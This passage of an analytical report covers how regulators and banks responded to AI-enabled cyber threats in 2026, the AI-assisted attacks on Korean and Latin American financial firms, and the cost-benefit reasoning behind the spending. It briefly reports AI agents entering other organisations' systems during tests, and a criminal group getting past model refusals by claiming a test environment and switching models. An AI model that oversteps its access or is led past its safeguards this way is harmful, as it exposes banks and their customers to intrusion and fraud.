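On 6 October Dimon told Bloomberg TV that the risks from AI "went up 10-fold after Mythos", and Bloomberg's *‘Legitimate concern’* (2026) put the remark in its headline. He gave no measurement, and it isn't clear what had grown tenfold. He might have meant the chance of an attack, the number of attacks or the losses an attack could cause. If he meant the yearly chance of a severe attack on a large bank, a tenfold rise could have taken it from 0.1% to 1% or from 5% to 50%, depending on the starting figure.

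Dimon's opinion deserves some weight because JPMorgan had Mythos before its competitors did, but it is an experienced executive's judgement that nobody can check against data. He was also talking about AI agents as well as hackers. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had acknowledged that AI agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. Dimon called the trouble agents could cause "a legitimate concern", but said he was "not going to get hysterical" over whether it was existential.

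### What supervisors demanded

The ECB made the firmest demand. Claudia Buch (2026), its head of banking supervision, sent banks' chief executives a letter on 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, that gave them until 31 October to submit a plan. The Greek outlet InfoCom put the number of banks at 110.

Each plan had to set out specific measures, their funding and staffing, who was responsible for them and the deadlines. Buch wanted banks to begin by patching faster, watching more closely for intruders and checking on their suppliers, giving priority to systems that can be reached from the internet. In the longer term, she wanted them to replace outdated technology and practise recovering from an attack. She advised them to assume that their outer defences would fail.

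Her letter was less dramatic than many of officials' remarks that spring. She wrote that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. She called this a long-term shift not tied to any single tool, and did not name Mythos or Anthropic. Banks would therefore have had much the same work to do even if Anthropic had oversold its model.

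The immediate burden on banks was modest. To free up staff, the ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to February 2027. According to InfoCom, the ECB planned no penalties for banks that fell short, though it would compare their plans and follow up on any gaps. Replacing old systems could cost far more than writing a plan, but in its letter the ECB let each bank decide how much to do.

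On the same day the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, published a formal warning. Like the Bank of England's July report, *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) said that a rush of critical patches could itself cause outages if banks skip some of their usual tests. The ESRB had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

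That concern is reasonable, but the ESRB overstated the evidence elsewhere. It wrote that the latest models could carry out "fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems", whereas the British tests had shown complete attacks only on undefended, simulated networks. It also expected attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short to medium term, without estimating either benefit.

Other central banks asked for less. Andrew Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said the Bank of England's approach was "not about issuing edicts". According to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026), US regulators had set no formal expectations by 29 May. The ECB's letter also covered the European units of Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan (Pape, 2026), so some of the American banks from the April meeting still had to meet a deadline.

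American regulators became more active in the autumn, but focused mostly on how banks themselves use AI. By mid-October the Federal Reserve and two other agencies were asking banks whether they used Chinese models and whether they could shut down autonomous systems, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*. On 4 November one of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued a framework for its examiners that created no new requirements or expectations for banks, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

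Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in October that regulators were moving in the wrong direction. In FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*, she objected to a new rule that lets examiners act on a weakness only if it is "likely", not merely possible, to materially harm the bank's finances. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but her objection makes sense for this kind of danger, because a flaw with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe may be well worth fixing even though the catastrophe is unlikely.

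The government that called the first emergency meeting put the least written pressure on its banks. Its officials may still have been sincere, since they generally preferred light regulation and could press banks in private. Michelle Bowman told a House committee in early December that the Fed works "very closely" with the financial sector to find and patch vulnerabilities, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

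The ECB had begun assessing the banks' plans by 9 November, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). Eleven days later, Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and given nearly three-quarters of them poor scores. That supports the officials' claim that many banks were badly prepared. It doesn't show how easily an attacker could exploit the deficiencies, since supervisors use the word for minor failings as well as serious ones.

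The European Banking Authority's autumn review found the banking sector well capitalised, liquid and profitable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). Capital helps a bank absorb the losses from an attack, but it can't bring a payment system back online.

### Attacks in which criminals used AI

On 11 May, Google announced the first known case of hackers using AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day. According to Joshi's summary, the exploit could bypass two-factor authentication, the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, that many banks and other companies require. Google thought its discovery might have prevented "a mass exploitation event". The case showed that criminals could already use AI for the skill that had made Mythos famous, though it involved only one exploit, which Google caught before the group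 used it widely.

The most serious case involving banks came to light in South Korea on 30 September. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The victims included Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, three of the country's largest banks. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) called the case the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

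Officials became more confident that attackers had used AI as the investigation went on. On 4 October the country's chief financial regulator said only that he could not rule out the use of AI. Two days later President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that attackers had used AI agents in at least some of the cases. Investigators had found traces of Artex, an open-source Chinese-language tool that uses AI to probe systems for weaknesses. CrowdStrike then said that a person in China had likely used a Chinese-developed agent together with Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming product.

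The damage was limited. The attackers got into outlying systems but not the banks' core networks, and investigators found no sign that they had taken data they could use directly for payments, according to Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*. They did take loan records, which could make fraud more convincing because a caller who knows the details of someone's loan application can easily pass for the bank.

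The attacks also provide some figures on speed, which had been one of the officials' main worries. Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* reported that Shinhan took more than 15 hours to detect its breach, Hana almost 42 and KB Kookmin almost 68. In November the FBI said some intruders using Artex had gained administrator powers in under three hours. An intruder that fast would have had those powers for about 12 hours before Shinhan detected the breach, though the FBI's figure may not apply to the Korean cases.

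Much of what went wrong was ordinary. Korean regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies, such as missing patches, at 130 of them. They also criticised firms for weak login checks and for keeping too much data. Practitioners who thought fixing flaws was the real bottleneck would have expected this.

Another case from October involved CyberCartel, a criminal group that used Claude, SpaceX's Grok and an agent from Moonshot AI to attack more than 400 Latin American institutions, including banks and payment apps, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. The group told the models they were working in a test environment, and switched to another model if one refused. It stole passwords and got into some customers' accounts. The research came from Straiker, a security startup that benefits from attention to such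 attacks, so its count of victims needs confirmation.

Mythos does not appear in the published accounts of the Korean attacks, and CyberCartel apparently did not use it. Officials correctly predicted that criminals would soon use AI against banks, but restricting one model could not prevent this, as Schneier argued. The attacks are poor evidence that Mythos itself was a danger to banks, since nobody has reported that a criminal had it.

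Some attacks that autumn may have had nothing to do with AI. The French bank BRED shut down its online banking and mobile app after an attack on 1 December exposed customers' personal data, and gradually restored access from 3 December, according to Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026). Despite its headline, the article gives no evidence that the attackers used AI. ING's Tonella said his bank also switches systems off "at the first smell" of trouble, because it considers an intrusion worse than losing a service for a few hours. If many banks did this during the same scare, customers could face widespread outages even if no attack on a payment system succeeded.

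### When preparation pays for itself

Nobody knows how much the banks' spending lowered the chance of a disaster, but it's easy to calculate how much it would have to. As an illustration, suppose a bank spends $200 million to avert a $20 billion loss. The cost is 1% of the loss, so the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of that loss by one percentage point. The $200 million resembles Moynihan's figure, while the $20 billion is invented. Other amounts give very different answers:

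| Spending | To avert a $5 billion loss | To avert a $20 billion loss | To avert a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1 point | 0.25 points | 0.05 points |
| $200 million | 4 points | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| $1 billion | 20 points | 5 points | 1 point |

Spending $200 million to prevent a $20 billion loss would pay for itself only if it cut the chance of that loss by at least one percentage point. If the chance was only 0.5% to begin with, the spending could not pay for itself even by removing the danger completely. If the chance was 2%, the spending would have to halve it, and if it was 10%, a reduction of one-tenth would be enough.

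What Dimon meant by tenfold therefore matters. A rise in probability from 0.2% to 2% would change the $200 million from a certain waste to a worthwhile expense, provided the repairs removed at least half of the danger. A sceptic and a central banker can accept this arithmetic and disagree only about the starting probability.

The calculation leaves out some costs and benefits. If rushed patches caused outages costing another $100 million, the repairs would have to lower the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points instead of one. But repairing a flaw also protects against criminals who don't use AI, and Bank of America would eventually have fixed some of its flaws without the alarm, so the alarm accounts for only part of the spending.

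### Why a quiet year cannot settle the dispute

By 5 December there had been no public report of an AI-assisted attack stopping a large bank or payment network. Sceptics can see this as a sign that officials overreacted in April. Officials can reply that banks prevented such an attack by taking the warning seriously and fixing their flaws in time. The lack of a reported attack is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right.

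A quiet year would be weak evidence about the size of the risk even if the warning had prevented nothing, because severe attacks are rare. If one person put the chance of a disaster by December at 2% and another put it at 0.1%, both would have expected a quiet year, the first with 98% confidence and the second with 99.9%. An observer who initially thought them equally likely to be right should now give the second person only a 50.5% chance of being right. If repairs had cut the first person's estimate to 1%, that figure should be 50.2%.

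A disaster would not have settled the matter either, because the intruder might have got in with a stolen password, without using Mythos. A rise in attacks in 2026 might only continue a trend that was under way before anyone had heard of the model. The governor of Cyprus's central bank, Christodoulos Patsalides, counted about 800 publicly disclosed cyberattacks in 2025 that were political or aimed at critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022.

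Stronger evidence could come from banks' logs and independent tests. The logs might show intruders trying a flaw that the bank had repaired a few weeks earlier, which would be a direct sign that the repair had blocked an attack. Independent testers could take a sample of the flaws that Mythos found in banks, check whether older models also find them, and see how many can be combined to reach the payment systems. They could also run Mythos against a copy of a bank's network with the usual security staff on duty, which no published test has done.

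Another possibility is to compare banks, because some large American banks had Mythos from April while euro area banks still lacked it in July. If the model mattered, banks with it should have suffered fewer successful attacks than similar banks without it. But similar banks are hard to find, because those with early access were among the biggest in the world, with larger security budgets and probably more determined attackers.

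Banks hold most of this evidence and have good reason to keep it secret, since a list of their past weaknesses would help attackers. The ECB's comparison of the plans it received could collect some of it. But Buch promised to share the conclusions only with the banks, and the plans describe what banks intend to do, not which attacks they have stopped.
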